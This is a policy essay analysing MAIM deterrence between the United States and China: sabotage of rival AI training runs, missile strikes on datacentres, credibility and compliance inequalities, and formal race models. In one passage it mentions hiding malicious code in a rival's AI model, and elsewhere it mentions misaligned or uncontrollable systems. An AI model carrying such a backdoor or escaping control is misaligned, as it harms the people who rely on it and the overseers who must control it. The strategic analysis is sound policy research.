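When a project breaks down, its owners have to work out whether somebody attacked it. Large training runs often fail without any sabotage. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, mostly because of faulty hardware. A careful saboteur could disguise an attack as one of these failures. MIRI expects that developers, who follow a model's performance closely, would notice interference before a run finished and could return to an earlier saved version, but it allows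 that they might not notice the damage at once.

The owners could also make the opposite mistake and blame an enemy for an accident. Large computer systems sometimes fail because of faulty network equipment or a badly tested software update, and several failures close together can look suspicious even when they are unrelated.

Suppose China had just warned that it would disable a threatening AI project, and a series of failures then hit an American AI company's datacentres. Officials in Washington would have an obvious suspect and face strong pressure to respond before engineers had found the cause.

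Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence by sabotage doesn't depend on attribution, because a company that expects its project to fail has less reason to start, no matter who sabotages it. This is true of deterrence by denial, but they also argue that mild early sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. That warning fails if the developer blames a ruined training run on faulty chips, replaces them and starts again.

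## Whether a threat against a superintelligence project would be believed

Suppose the United States and China can each detect when the other has fully automated its AI research. In the strike inequality, q (the chance that the project is real) is then 1, and a government gains by attacking if r × L is greater than C. A rival has reason to believe the threat if the declarer would be better off carrying it out.

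The table below uses invented numbers, on a scale where a nuclear war is a loss of 1,000 for each country. The loss from a rival's superintelligence (L) is 100 if it would mean lasting inferiority, and 1,000 if it would be as bad as a nuclear war. Covert sabotage lowers the project's chance of success by 5 percentage points. It brings a direct loss of 5 and a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, which adds 10, so C is 15. A missile attack on datacentres lowers the chance of success by 30 points. It brings a direct loss of 30 and a 30 per cent risk of nuclear war, which adds 300, so C is 330.

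| Attack | Loss feared (L) | Expected benefit (r × L) | Cost (C) | Worth attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 100 | 5 | 15 | No |
| Covert sabotage | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | Yes |
| Missile attack | 100 | 30 | 330 | No |
| Missile attack | 1,000 | 300 | 330 | No |

A government with these beliefs would sabotage a rival it feared enough, but would not bomb it. The most believable threat is also the one that would do least to stop the project. In the last row, though, the benefit is close to C. If missiles lowered the project's chance of success by 50 percentage points, the benefit would be 500, which is more than C. The benefit would also exceed C if the risk of nuclear war were only 20 per cent, because C would fall to 230.

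### Stopping a project or delaying it

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, because developers can restore the last good version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips come in different makes and belong to different companies, so it would be hard to reach them all with malicious software before somebody switched off the power. In two role-playing exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down but neither stopped, though MIRI concedes that this is a small sample.

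Missiles could do more damage at each site, but Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If an attack nevertheless destroyed nine-tenths of a country's AI chips, and training methods kept improving threefold a year (the rate that Scher and colleagues cite), the surviving tenth could do after about two years what the whole stock could do before the attack. The actual delay would probably be longer, because researchers would have fewer chips for the experiments that improve those methods.

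Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the cost of protecting a project, and a blockade of scarce chips, could slow it further. The delays from repeated attacks could also add up. Suppose a project needs 12 months of undisturbed work and a rival attacks it every four months. If each attack destroys one month's work, the project takes 15 months. If each destroys three months' work, it takes three years, and if each destroys four, it never finishes. But the attacker would have to keep finding new weaknesses, because the developer would repair the old ones.

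A saboteur might also make a finished model unusable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes.

How much delay is enough depends on what the attacker fears. A country that is six months behind and fears its rival's lead needs to delay the rival by about six months while continuing its own work. If the attacker thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, catching up doesn't help, and the delay has to last until somebody learns how to control such a system or both countries agree to stop.

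### Attacking a country with nuclear weapons

Israel and the United States bombed or invaded Iraq, Syria and Iran to stop weapons projects, and none of those countries had a nuclear weapon. North Korea deterred the United States in 1994 mainly with artillery. The Cuban missile crisis is the only case in this history where a state that declared a rival's technology intolerable forced a nuclear-armed state to back down, and Kennedy had to offer something in return. The missiles in Cuba were also outside Soviet territory, while a missile attack on a datacentre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would hit the homeland of a nuclear power.

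In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon compares a confrontation between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Nuclear weapons turn it into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker side that cares more can win. In a dispute over superintelligence, neither side would have an obvious advantage, because the attacker would fear for its future and the target would be under attack at home.

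Threats of smaller attacks are easier to believe. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that there must be some level below which a limited or ambiguous attack would carry little risk of a nuclear response, although nobody can be sure in advance where it lies. Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia and struck airfields there without provoking a nuclear response, though the two countries were already at war. Mueller also doubts that a country could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate only against the attacker's own AI projects. A country losing the race might be glad to see both sides' projects damaged, since its rival would lose more.

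Defenders of MAIM argue that when a state's survival is at stake, its threats are believable even if carrying them out would do it great harm. Most governments put their own survival first, and Delaney thinks a Chinese government expecting to lose its sovereignty would take great risks to keep it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that once AI has mostly automated AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. On that assumption, a rival would have to act early or lose its chance.

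This argument can justify sabotage without justifying a missile attack. With the numbers in the table, a missile attack is worthwhile only if L is above 1,100, meaning the government thinks its rival's superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear war. Human extinction would be worse, so a government convinced that its rival would lose control of the system might set L that high. Fear of foreign domination would be less likely to lead it to do so.

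Fearon's view of nuclear weapons also implies a smaller L. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, with no realistic way to test them together. Fearon doubts that a superintelligence could make anyone confident of success. If he is right, a country that lost the race could still prevent an invasion. Otherwise, L could be enormous, but the threatened country would have to act while its nuclear weapons still deterred its rival. Mueller points out that leaders will act on their beliefs about such capabilities, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

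China currently has more to fear from an American project than the United States has from a Chinese one, because American companies are ahead. That makes L larger for China, but Washington still might not believe a Chinese threat. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might prefer to let American companies do the difficult work and then copy it, or might doubt that Washington could control what a private laboratory had built.

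The United States can try to slow a Chinese project by withholding chips, which is much less dangerous than bombing it. The United States also has less reason to attack while it expects to stay ahead. An American threat to attack would be easier to believe if export controls had failed and China were about to take the lead.

### What a state that complied would receive

A believable threat may still not deter. If the target is sure that complying will keep it safe, s_c (its chance of being struck even if it complies) is zero. The target's inequality then becomes

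s_d > G / (G + H)

where s_d is the chance that an attack would stop it if it defied the threat, G is what it gains from success, and H is the harm from being struck. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a general model of how coalitions deter an attacker, has the same threshold.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units to the target. If a strike would do 25 units of harm beyond the loss of the project, the target complies only if it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 80 per cent. If the extra harm would be 400 units, that threshold falls to 20 per cent. Covert sabotage usually does little extra harm and, in the earlier table, lowers the chance of success by only 5 points, so the target could fully believe a threat of sabotage and still carry on.

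Weak assurance raises these thresholds. If the target thinks s_c is 0.3, the necessary chance of being stopped rises from 80 to 86 per cent for the mild attack, and from 20 to 44 per cent for the severe one.

A one-sided American warning would offer China little beyond avoiding an attack, because the United States would go on building what it had forbidden China to build. For China, G would then include protection from American dominance as well as the other benefits of superintelligence. If that doubled G to 200 and s_c stayed at 0.3, deterring China with the severe attack would require a 53 per cent chance of stopping it. A Chinese warning to the United States would have the same weakness if China continued its own work.

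The declarer could promise not to abuse its advantage. Delaney suggests that the United States could forbid its AI systems to help overthrow foreign governments or to build successors without the same rule. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers similar rules but notes that existing training methods sometimes fail to make AI systems behave as intended. China would also have to believe that American leaders would keep the rules once nobody could force them to. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and better AI training would solve only part of it.

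Mutual limits offer more because each country gives up its own project in return for its rival's restraint, which inspectors can check for as long as the agreement lasts. Each country would have less fear of being overtaken, so G might fall to 50, and inspections might lower s_c to 0.05. The severe threat would then need only a 16 per cent chance of success. Delaney thinks a China frightened enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own projects, which would make it easier for Washington to agree.

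The political obstacle is that neither side wants to stop first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma, because each country would prefer both to stop but needs confidence that the other will. They point out that the belief driving the race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also makes the race more likely to cause a war. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

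### Could restraint be stable?

One objection to MAIM is that it has no stable equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that neither side would gain by changing alone. Nuclear retaliation would be devastating and almost certain. Sabotage is uncertain and may only delay a project, while the prize for building superintelligence could be practically unlimited. According to this argument, each side always does better by racing than by holding back.

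If racing is always the better choice, however, both sides will race, which is a bad equilibrium but still an equilibrium. Treating the prize as infinite also leads to absurd results, because even a tiny chance of winning would justify any loss. With a very large but finite prize, the target's inequality still applies. If G is 10,000 and H is 1,000, the target complies only if it thinks its chance of being stopped is above 91 per cent. Sabotage is unlikely to be that reliable, which is a serious problem for MAIM but doesn't make deterrence impossible in principle.

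Several researchers have published formal models of the race, although most of them leave out sabotage. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay c, the expected cost of catastrophe. A country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than one half. Each country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival if

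(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left side is 24. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would do better by staying cautious. If c is 40, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same. Abraham and colleagues find that when the countries choose repeatedly, cooperation is easier if the breakthrough seems distant and caution brings large benefits in the meantime. They assume that both countries agree about the risks and rewards, but the United States and China may not.

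*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. It assumes that a state which wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that pausing removes the danger. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If each state thinks the catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, both race. If each thinks it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause too. When the states are unevenly matched, the leader may pause while the other races to catch up.

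Tan (2025) reaches a bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A country must decide whether to deploy a powerful AI system before its rival does. The size of a possible catastrophe doesn't affect this decision, because both countries suffer equally whoever causes it. Suppose a safe system is worth 100 to the country that deploys it, deployment costs 10, and there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000. Going first is worth −350 and going second −400. If each country would lose only 100, the figures are 10 and −40, so going first is still better by 50.

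This conclusion holds only if somebody deploys the system. If the country in second place could stop its rival half the time, and did not then deploy its own system, it would avoid an expected loss of 200 in the first case and 20 in the second, before counting its losses from the attack. A larger catastrophe would therefore strengthen the argument for sabotage, even though it does not affect the choice between going first and going second.

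*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. In the simplest version, both would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the situation less stable, though shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. These results give more support to MAIM's prediction that rivals will sabotage each other than to the hope that doing so will keep them safe.

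Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could expect to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM keeps both sides ready to strike first. A country that reached superintelligence before an attack arrived might be able to prevent it, so the threat gives the country a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can replace it with something easier to verify.

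A threat to sabotage a superintelligence project may be difficult to carry out if covert methods stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that AI could improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage becomes less and less feasible. Governments would then have to rely more on open attacks, such as missile strikes, which are far more likely to start a war.

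### When each side would be right

Delaney sees a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect that, Delaney sees a 60 per cent chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance of the outcome MAIM's supporters want, and about a 17 per cent chance that China would attack and the United States would refuse to back down. These are one analyst's rough judgements, but they show that a sincere threat can still lead to war instead of restraint.

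MAIM's supporters would be right if leading projects continued to depend on a few large datacentres and scarce chips, so that attackers could do damage faster than developers could repair it. Leaders would also have to fear losing the race about as much as they feared nuclear war, and think that sabotage was unlikely to start such a war. The threat would work best if the country making it accepted the same limits. Even then, it might not fully succeed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries under threat of sabotage might still build a dangerous, misaligned system.

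The critics would be right if developers could build superintelligence with a modest number of scattered chips, or restore their work quickly after each attack, or if it arrived in many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. If nuclear weapons still protected the country that fell behind, it would have much less reason to risk attacking the country ahead, which would have little reason to believe the threat.
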